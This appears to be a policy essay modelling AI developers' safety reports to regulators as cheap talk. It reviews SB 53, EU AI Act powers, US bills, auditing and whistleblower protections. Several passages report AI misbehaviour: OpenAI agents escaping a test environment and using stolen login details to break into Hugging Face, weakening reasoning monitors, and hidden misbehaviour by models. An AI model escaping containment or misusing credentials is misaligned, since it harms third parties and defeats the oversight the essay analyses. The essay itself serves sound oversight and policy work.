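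The admission is easier to believe than a reassurance would be, because a developer has little to gain from making its safety record look worse than it is. But it doesn't show that the report is complete. Anthropic had one of its models check the draft against internal documents, and its output included the objection that the company had entirely redacted one of the incidents most informative about how its models behave. Outsiders can't judge whether the redaction was reasonable. The Trust had not requested an outside review.

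Getting such facts from outside is slow. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents involving its models, US Representative Greg Casar's office (2026) sent it a list of questions that the company had not fully answered. These included which models and what period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the company could now confirm that there were no other incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed how much the company had volunteered in August, but found several steps in its argument about hidden misbehaviour hard for an outsider to evaluate.

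The tests that outsiders can repeat are also becoming less useful. The August report covers an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2, which staff found noticeably better at many internal tasks. According to Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in its models' capabilities. A regulator could rerun those tests and get the same scores as Anthropic, but would have to rely on the judgement of people who had worked with Model 2 to learn how much more capable it was.

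## A worked model of a developer reporting to a regulator

A regulator who has only a developer's word that her system is safe can still learn something from it if he knows how her interests differ from his. In the simplest case, what he learns depends on the highest risk each of them would accept.

Economists have published several models that come close to this situation. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, study firms that advise a regulator by cheap talk on whether to approve an innovation, with AI as one of their examples, but they mainly ask how competition between the firms affects the advice. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model an AI developer who bears only part of the harm she causes. Their regulator learns about that harm from a trial release, not from anything she tells him. *AI Testing Should Account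 for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for more game theory on AI evaluations and on the safety cases that rely on them.

Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, give the general form of a cheap-talk game in which the receiver can only say yes or no. The example below applies it with invented numbers, which illustrate how the incentives work but aren't estimates for any real company.

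### Two cut-offs

Let r be the expected harm from approving the system, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows r and the regulator doesn't. If the regulator approves the system, the regulator gains c − r and the developer gains k − r. If the regulator refuses, both get nothing. The regulator therefore wants to approve when r is below c, and the developer wants approval when r is below k.

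The developer's cut-off is higher than the regulator's because she bears only part of the harm. Suppose approval brings each of them a benefit of 0.3, and she bears 60% of the harm. She gains 0.3 − 0.6r, which is positive as long as r is below 0.5. Dividing her gain by 0.6 gives 0.5 − r, so her cut-off k is 0.5, while the regulator's cut-off c is 0.3.

The developer sends the message most likely to win approval when the risk is below k, and the one least likely to when it is above k. However many messages she can choose from, the regulator in effect hears only "approve" or "refuse", so a 200-page report that nobody can check conveys no more than one of those words. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, prove that in games with two actions and finitely many states, two messages can achieve everything that a larger number can.

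"Refuse" tells the regulator that the risk is above k, so he refuses. "Approve" tells him that it is somewhere between 0 and k, which makes the average k/2. He follows the recommendation if

k/2 ≤ c

The highest risk she would accept must be no more than twice the highest he would accept. If approval benefits them equally, she must therefore bear at least half of the harm.

The regulator hears "approve" with probability k and then gains c − k/2 on average, so his expected gain from talk is k(c − k/2). If he knew the risk, his expected gain would be c²/2.

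| c | k | Average risk after "approve" | What the regulator does | His gain | His gain if fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Follows her advice | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.35 | Refuses everything | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 | Follows her advice | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 | Approves everything | 0.10 | 0.18 |

With c = 0.3 and k = 0.7, the regulator refuses even a system with no risk. Its developer can't convince him that it is safe, because a developer whose system has a risk of 0.69 would say the same things.

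With c = 0.6, a regulator who hears nothing approves everything and gains 0.1. Advice from a developer with k = 0.8 raises his gain by 0.06, because he refuses the riskiest fifth of systems when she tells him to. Once k reaches 1, she always wants approval, like the manufacturer, and her advice changes nothing.

A small increase in k can wipe out the developer's gain while barely changing the regulator's. With c = 0.3, her average gain is k²/2 as long as he listens, so it grows from 0.125 at k = 0.5 to 0.18 at k = 0.6. Just above 0.6, he stops listening and her gain drops to zero. His gain has by then shrunk gradually to zero.

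The limit of 0.6 depends on how common risky systems are. Suppose the likelihood of a risk r falls in a straight line to zero at r = 1. The average risk below 0.7 is then about 0.29, so the regulator can trust even a developer with k = 0.7. But he needs to get those odds from a source other than the developer, who would like him to think that most systems are safe.

### Adding a penalty

Suppose the developer expects to pay a penalty p if the regulator approves a system on her recommendation and its risk is above c. Recommending such a system now gains her k − r − p, so she does it only if the risk is below k − p. She still recommends systems with a risk below c, because they carry no penalty. Her new cut-off is the higher of k − p and c.

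With c = 0.3 and k = 0.7, the results are:

| Penalty | Her cut-off | Systems approved | Regulator's gain | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 60% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.025 | 0.185 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.045 | 0.165 |

A penalty of 0.1 is just enough to make the developer's recommendation worth following, and a penalty of 0.4 makes her want what the regulator wants. Without a penalty he would refuse everything, so she does better under any penalty in the table, even after paying it. She gains most from the 0.1 penalty and would lobby for it, but it leaves the regulator no better off than if he had refused everything. A developer with k = 0.5, whom he already trusts, would oppose any penalty.

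These are expected penalties. If only one false recommendation in ten is discovered, an expected penalty of 0.4 requires a fine of 4, ten times the most she could gain from a false recommendation. She may not have that much money. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) models a firm whose liability is capped below the damage it can cause, and a regulator who can punish it only after damage has occurred. If fines here were capped at 0.5, the expected penalty would be at most 0.05, too little to restore trust.

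The effect of the penalty also depends on whether it applies only to approved systems. If the developer is fined only when a bad system reaches the public, and she expects the regulator to ignore her, she risks nothing by recommending every system, so he is right to ignore her. If she can also be fined over a system he refused, because an auditor later measures its risk, then a false recommendation is risky even when he ignores it. Sanesi and Vaccari point out that a sender whom nobody believes has no reason to incur a penalty by lying, which gives the receiver a reason to start believing her.

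Even an expected penalty of 0.05 then has some effect. If the regulator approves half of the systems she recommends, she will recommend one with a risk r above 0.3 only if (0.7 − r)/2 is more than 0.05, or r is below 0.6. The average risk of the systems she recommends is then exactly 0.3, so he is willing to approve half of them. He gains nothing from this, but he does approve some systems.

### A developer who does not know the risk

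So far the developer has known r exactly. Take c = 0.3 and k = 0.55, so that the regulator would follow a fully informed developer. Now suppose that her tests are uninformative one time in ten. Her best estimate is then 0.5, which is below her cut-off, so she recommends approval. This raises the average risk behind her approval recommendations from 0.275 to about 0.31, which is above c, so he refuses everything. If k were below 0.5, she would recommend refusal whenever her tests were uninformative, and he would still follow her recommendations.

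She may also be sincerely wrong. Suppose her interests match the regulator's exactly (k = c = 0.3), but she thinks every risk is half as large as it is. She then recommends systems with true risks of up to 0.6, just as a well-informed developer with k = 0.6 would. The penalty doesn't deter her, because she doesn't expect to incur it.

Guerreiro and colleagues find the same weakness in taxes on actual harm, since a developer who underestimates the harm also underestimates the tax. A tax that corrected for her optimism would work if the regulator knew her beliefs, but if he had to ask, she would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

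When uncertainty is high, their solution is for the regulator to allow a release to a limited number of users, then use the results to decide whether to permit a full release. He doesn't need to ask the developer anything, and in their model this approach gives the best possible outcome whatever she believes. It depends on his being able to withdraw the system after the trial. If he can't, he has to decide at the start using his own estimate of the risk.

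### Choosing what to find out

A developer can also decide which tests to run. Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, studies a sender who pays for information and whose choice of what to learn is hidden from the receiver. Pei proves that if the sender doesn't choose at random what to learn, she tells the receiver everything she has found out, because she could have saved money by not looking for anything she planned to withhold.

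In the approval example, a developer who expects the regulator to follow her needs to know only whether the risk is below k. With k = 0.5, she buys a test of whether the risk is below 0.5 and reports the result honestly. She never learns whether it is below 0.3, which is what the regulator wants to know. Even if he questioned all her staff under oath, he would still gain only 0.025. So a developer can be completely candid about the tests she ran and still have chosen them poorly.

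She may not test at all. If he followed her advice, she could recommend every system untested and gain k − ½ on average. When k is at least one half, knowing whether the risk is below k adds only

(1 − k)²/2

to that. The test is worth 0.125 to her at k = 0.5, 0.045 at k = 0.7 and 0.005 at k = 0.9, so the more biased she is, the less she will pay to learn the truth. With k = 0.55 it is worth about 0.10. If it cost 0.11 she would skip it and recommend approval anyway, and a regulator who knew the price would ignore her.

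Pei's result requires that the receiver can't see what the sender chose to learn. If he can, she may have reasons to learn things that she won't fully pass on. But the regulator can benefit if he picks the test himself. Suppose again that c = 0.3 and k = 0.7, where her report told him nothing useful, and that the test shows her only whether the risk is below 0.4 (a pass) or above it (a fail). If the system fails, its average risk is 0.7, so she no longer gains from approval and is willing to report the failure. If it passes, its average risk is 0.2, and he approves. On average he gains 0.04, nearly as much as if he knew the exact risk.

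The regulator can't lower the pass mark to 0.3. If he did, a system that failed would have an average risk of 0.65, and the developer would still want him to approve it. She must also not see the underlying score, just as the agency had to be kept from learning the exact need.

Monitoring which tests a firm runs can also have a drawback. In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) study a bank that can build several risk models and choose which to show its regulator. The regulator can find the others by monitoring the bank, but monitoring leads the bank to produce less information. They conclude that heavy monitoring is worthwhile when the bank's own gain from the information is very high or very low.

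### A regulator who does not know the developer's cut-off

The regulator has to know k to interpret "approve", but a company's true appetite for risk is hard to observe. Suppose c = 0.3 and most developers are cautious, with k = 0.4, but some are reckless, with k = 1, and recommend everything. The regulator gains 0.04 on average from following a cautious developer and loses 0.2 on average from following a reckless one. If one developer in ten is reckless, he still gains 0.016 on average by following everybody. If more than one in six is reckless, he does better to refuse everybody, so even the cautious developers are refused.

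In general, he follows the recommendation if

(average of k²) / (2 × average of k) ≤ c

For a given average k, the left side grows as the values of k spread out, because developers with a high k recommend more often and their recommendations are also worse. Uncertainty about the developer's bias therefore reduces the regulator's trust, even if the regulator is right about the bias on average.

A cautious developer can't avoid this by describing herself as cautious, since a reckless one would say the same. She could offer to face an expected penalty of 0.7 for a false recommendation. That is enough to align even a developer with k = 1, so the regulator could follow the recommendation of any developer who accepted the penalty, without knowing her k. An honest developer who knew the risk exactly would never incur the penalty, but one who might misjudge the risk would be accepting a large fine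 for honest mistakes.

### Approval by degrees

Regulators can often allow a limited release, for example to vetted users only. Suppose that the regulator can choose any extent of release from 0 to 1. He wants it to equal 1 − r, the developer wants 0.05 more, and each loses the squared distance from what they want. This is the Crawford-Sobel model with a state of 1 − r, so she can reveal only which of three intervals contains the risk:

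| What the developer conveys | Extent of release |
|---|---|
| The risk is above 0.87 | 0.07 |
| The risk is between 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.30 |
| The risk is below 0.53 | 0.73 |

As in the budget example, the most favourable report is the vaguest, so a system with a risk of 0.01 gets the same release as one with a risk of 0.5.

Communication breaks down more easily when the regulator has more options, because small exaggerations become worthwhile for the developer. With a bias of 0.3, she can convey nothing if every extent of release is possible. If the only options are full release and none, she recommends release when the risk is below 0.8, and the regulator follows her advice because the average risk in those cases is 0.4. He still does better with the full range of options, even though he learns nothing from her. He then picks an extent of one half and loses 0.083 on average, compared with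 0.173 when he follows her advice with only two options.

The cost of testing can change the pattern in the table. Pei assumes that information costs the sender an amount proportional to its value to a decision maker. With a bias of 0.05, the table's pattern is possible only if the cost is less than 0.8 times that value. If the cost is between 1.2 and 2 times that value, Pei finds equilibria with the opposite pattern, in which the developer would be more precise about safe systems than about dangerous ones.

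### Staff, managers and rivals

A company's safety staff may not want what its managers want. Suppose that c = 0.3, the managers have a k of 0.7, and the staff would accept a risk of at most 0.2. If the staff can talk to the regulator directly, he follows their recommendation and gains 0.04, compared with nothing when he heard only from the managers. The managers' advice adds nothing here, because when they recommend approval and the staff don't, the average risk is 0.45 and he refuses.

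The staff are useful to the regulator because their cut-off is close to his. If they would accept a risk of at most 0.05, his gain drops to about 0.014, since they would object to most of the systems he wants. If they own enough shares to think like the managers, he gains nothing by asking them.

The staff have less influence if they can speak only to their managers. Suppose the managers know nothing about the risk except what the staff tell them. A warning means that the risk is above 0.2, so it is 0.6 on average. The managers would accept that risk, so they would recommend the system despite the warning. A stronger warning wouldn't help, because the staff would use the strongest words available for every risk above 0.2. The regulator would hear "approve" about every system and learn nothing, even though the staff knew the exact risk.

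This changes when the senders have evidence. Sanesi and Vaccari show that the receiver always makes the right decision if two senders biased in opposite directions can both prove the truth. The managers prove the level of risk when it is below 0.3, and the staff prove it when it is above 0.3. If senders can lie at a cost, an opposing source still helps the receiver as long as that source's cost of lying is high enough, but it can also introduce distortions.

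Rival companies can also advise the regulator, though their advice may be worse. In Callander and Li's model, a firm that already dominates the market has something to lose, so if it is the only one developing the innovation, it recommends approval only when the innovation improves on its existing product, and the regulator is right to believe it. A newcomer, whose k is 1 in the terms used here, earns nothing unless the regulator approves, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the new market, regardless of the harm.

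As more newcomers join, the established firm is less likely to win the new market, and it won't recommend an innovation that would let a rival win it. A regulator that refuses by default therefore approves less often, even though the best product on offer is likely to be better.

This conclusion depends on which equilibrium the firms play. If three or more firms all know the truth, there is also an equilibrium in which they all tell it, because a single liar would stand out. Callander and Li set that equilibrium aside because most of the firms would gain nothing by taking part. They also restrict their model to innovations whose effects nobody can document in advance and whose harms are hard to undo.

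## Inspection powers, outside audits and penalties for false claims

A regulator who can't rely on a developer's word can try to raise the penalties for lying, catch more lies, check more facts directly or hear from more people. As of December 2026, California and the European Union have laws that do some of this. Britain tests models before release only when their developers agree, and the US Congress is considering several bills but has passed none.

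### California's fine for false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have four main duties:

- They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.
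- By the time they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.
- They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

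SB 53 also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, so developers risk a penalty if they lie in these summaries. Without that ban, the summaries would be cheap talk. The word "misleading" matters because a developer can deceive with true statements, for example by reporting only its favourable tests. The ban applies even if nobody relies on the statement, so a developer whom nobody believes still takes a risk by lying.

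However, the civil penalty is small, at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in less than a day. If the Attorney General catches one false statement in ten, the expected fine is at most $100,000, and the fine alone would deter only lies worth less than that to the company. A company caught lying may also lose customers and public trust. The maximum was $10 million before legislators amended the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

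The same amendments added an exception for good-faith statements that are reasonable under the circumstances. This protects developers from penalties for honest mistakes, but it means that a case may depend on what the company knew at the time. Because the statement must also be reasonable, it should be harder for a company to defend a false claim by saying it never ran the relevant test.

SB 53 does little to help the state detect a lie. It doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services test a model or inspect a company. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. Keeping the full text preserves evidence for a later lawsuit, but someone has to suspect a problem before they would sue.

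The duty to report incidents also has a gap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Such a break-in might still qualify if the model had deceived its developer, but not if the deception took place in a test designed to provoke it.

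According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 is based on the idea that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state should trust them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. So far the law is stronger on trust than on verification. California has since passed two more laws, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would make independent testing compulsory throughout training and deployment. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

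### What the EU can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists three that the Commission exercises through its AI Office: demanding documents (Article 91), running its own evaluations (Article 92) and requesting corrective measures (Article 93).

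The first two powers let a regulator check more facts. The Office can use documents to examine internal facts that no test of the finished model would reveal, and it can run its own evaluations to search harder than the developer did for a dangerous ability. Both powers also make the Office more likely to catch a false claim, even if it uses them rarely, because a developer can't predict which claims it will check.

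The penalty for a false claim is also much higher than in California. Under Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, a company that supplies incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request for documents can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is up to €300 million.

Martino Lena argues that the Office will still miss the value judgements behind a safety claim. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it cautiously assumed that the model could have performed the dangerous tasks it refused, and counted those refusals as successes. A developer that counted them as failures would report a less capable model from the same answers, and both reports would be accurate. OpenAI also found that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become less reliable, but released the model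 anyway because it regarded the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. More testing can't determine whether that decision was acceptable.

As a remedy, Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers have to make such choices. Each company would state what it chose at each point and why. The Office could then see which companies regularly choose differently from the rest, without first deciding which choice is right. The stated reasons would still be cheap talk, but the choices would be easier to compare.

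### Access by consent

The UK's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary agreements to test models before release. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute early access to Mythos 5.1. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it.

The unravelling argument, that outsiders should assume the worst about a developer that refuses access, holds only if providing proof has no downside for the developer. A developer may refuse because testing would delay a release or expose secrets. Martino Lena thinks good faith, commercial judgement or outside pressure could explain either of Anthropic's decisions. Under voluntary access, a regulator can therefore check more facts only when the developer wants that, and can infer little from a refusal.

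The US federal government also relies on developers' consent. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* lists five developers that have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, review their models before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up another voluntary scheme, which gives the government access to models for up to 30 days. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

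In September, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the companies promised four layers of controls and audits, including an independent external audit. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. The companies have agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An external auditor adds another source of information about a company, but the company chooses the auditor.

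### Bills before Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government can require:

| Bill | Who tests | What else it would do | What it changes in the game |
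|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Number of informants |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before release | Number of informants, with refusal as the default |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Sets safety standards, makes developers liable for some harms and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Checkable facts, chance of detection and the developer's bias |

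The SAFE AI Act makes the developer liable when her model takes unintended actions that harm other people. This liability reduces her bias rather than punishing false claims. Because she bears more of the harm, the highest risk she would accept moves closer to the highest the regulator would accept, so he has more reason to believe her. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

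A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would carry much larger penalties than SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order to slow or shut down a system. Companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days. Lieu and a colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but companies might not have to report a similar incident under it. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

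### The case for auditors with deep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies can't earn justified trust just by publishing more, because they have good reasons to keep many details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. It proposes that private auditors examine confidential material and publish conclusions that others can use, as financial auditors do. The auditors would interview staff and examine the model's internals, how the company trained it, how the company used its computing power and how managers made safety decisions.

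Several features of the proposal address problems with safety cases. Auditors would choose their own measures of safety, so a company couldn't just pick the tests it expects to pass. They would examine the whole organisation, which would give them a better chance of finding problems like the contractor platforms where Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off. Their conclusions would lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer held.

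Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four levels. The first level matches the best audits being done in January 2026, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors use more confidential material and rely less on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, though neither can rule out significant deception.

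An audit also moves the problem of trust to another party. The public can't see the confidential evidence, so it has to believe the auditor, who has interests too.

### Auditors who want the next contract

Some reformers want the government to license private verification organisations and let developers choose among them. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes, can keep up with AI better than fixed rules.

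Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that such auditors would compete on speed and cost, and would ask for no more than the government's minimum. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and if an analyst doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government certification, but the penalties for bad ratings came many years later and never threatened their survival, while they would have lost business at once by being strict.

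Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten more years. If a bad report is certain to lose it the contract, honesty costs it $10 million. If only one false pass in five is ever discovered, the fine must exceed $50 million to deter the firm from giving one. Scholl notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000.

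Losing its reputation can hurt an auditor more than a fine. Clients abandoned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after Enron collapsed. But Scholl points out that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He also doubts that customers will demand strict AI audits. A building's buyer wants it to meet a strict fire code, but much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people who never bought it. Some customers may therefore prefer a developer who spends less on compliance.

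A reader of Scholl's article added that the rating agencies could at least read all the loan records. An auditor of an AI model can't yet interpret most of what happens inside it, so even an auditor with no reason to be lenient would certify only the part they could examine.

### Who appoints, who pays and who is liable

Brundage and colleagues share some of these worries. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. A supervisory body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

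A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress takes a weaker approach. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That would not change the audit firm's decision in the example above. The firm would be paid for this year's audit whatever it reported, but it would still lose the next ten years of work if its report was unfavorable.

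If the regulator assigned auditors at random, an auditor would no longer lose a client by writing an unfavorable report. Scholl acknowledges that people discussed random assignment as part of the solution for credit ratings, but he objects that it removes the competition that is supposed to make auditors better. A regulator could preserve some competition by giving more work to auditors whose earlier findings had proved correct. This would work better for common failures than for rare catastrophes, where an auditor could be far too lenient for years before anybody noticed.

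Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, don't depend on developers for contracts. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework of this kind, notes that there are only about five leading developers, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. But a rule requiring testing before release works only if the agency has enough staff and tools to test every new model. Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments for that expertise. Scholl sees political pressure as a danger for private verifiers too, because a government that sets their standards can still dispute their findings.

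Liability matters whoever does the testing. In the schemes that Scholl criticises, developers who join get partial protection from lawsuits. If the auditor is also lenient, the developer faces both a smaller penalty for harm and a lower chance that anyone discovers the danger in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore favours liability for severe harm with no blanket exemption, although it notes that nobody has yet turned this principle into a workable standard. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors and researchers only if they act in good faith and follow established best practices.

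### Employees who talk to outsiders

Employees can report problems that an auditor wouldn't think to ask about. In the worked model, safety staff were useful to the regulator only if their standards were close to his and they could speak to him without going through their managers.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee sues for retaliation, she must show that her report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way for legitimate reasons. This helps her because the company holds most of the records. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share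 the reports with their directors every quarter.

The list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Yet evaluators depend on employees to explain what they find. A dispute at OpenAI over such contacts shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge what happened.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also brought in METR to investigate the break-in, and METR published a detailed report in August.

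The researchers believe that OpenAI used a pretext to dismiss them. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. In an open letter, the three warned that dismissals like theirs would discourage colleagues from speaking openly, and that OpenAI might use the affair to end its work with outside auditors.

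OpenAI says a thorough investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, including a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes its statement at length. The company denied firing anyone for raising concerns, said it was forgiving of good-faith mistakes and promised to go ahead with plans to embed outside assessors. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi notes that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the three researchers what the further breach was, and that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

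Outsiders have little evidence apart from these statements. A company that wanted to silence critics could cite a breach of confidentiality, and employees who had mishandled secrets could blame their safety work. OpenAI's record of past disputes may be a reason to favour one account, but it isn't evidence of what these three people did. To check either account, someone independent would have to see the investigation's findings and the messages it relied on.

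The dismissals could reduce what evaluators hear even if OpenAI's account is true. An employee who doesn't know exactly what was allowed may decide it is safer not to talk to METR at all. But a company that can't punish real leaks will be reluctant to let evaluators in. Clear written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would help with both problems and make a later dispute easier to judge.

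### What a delay can signal

A developer can also try to show that she is careful by making a sacrifice, such as delaying her work. At the end of November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model to improve its security and alignment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports this and his legislative proposals, which include embedded evaluators and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

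A sacrifice is a good signal of care only if a careless developer wouldn't make it too. Suppose any developer loses 10 by delaying, before counting any benefits. A careful developer uses the time to fix faults, which is worth 6 to her, while a careless one gains nothing from it. If a reputation for care is worth 8, the careful developer gains 4 overall by delaying and the careless one would lose 2, so only the careful one delays. If the reputation is worth 12, the careless developer would gain 2, so both delay and outsiders can't distinguish them. The same delay is therefore weaker evidence of care when a reputation for care is worth more, for example while lawmakers are deciding how strictly to regulate.

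Outsiders may also misjudge how much a company gave up by delaying. They don't know the original schedule, and a company that was short of chips or had trouble with its data might have started late anyway. They may be able to check when training begins, but the company's stated reason for the timing is cheap talk. They may also take a delay as bad news, since a company that needs six more weeks for security has presumably found something to fix. If customers or regulators punish developers for such delays, developers will learn not to announce them or not to delay at all.

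Requests for regulation are just as hard to interpret. When several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Trump dismissed them and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could drive them into bankruptcy, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. If the rules really would bankrupt the companies, asking for them would be an unusually credible signal. But regulation can also benefit the companies that ask for it. The Decoder points out that compulsory reviews before release would favour large, well-funded developers and might shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

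Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds that the draft bill Anthropic gave to lawmakers in confidence conflicts with the company's reputation for taking costly actions. He argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could try to block a model under the draft, and it would have to ask a federal judge. Anthropic replied that the draft contained the same proposals the company had publicly supported since June.

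Amodei's November proposals included giving the government authority to block unsafe models. He may have been responding to new evidence of danger, criticism of the leaked draft, or both. Embedded evaluators could settle the narrower question of the delay if they could see the company's earlier plans and what its staff did with the extra six weeks.
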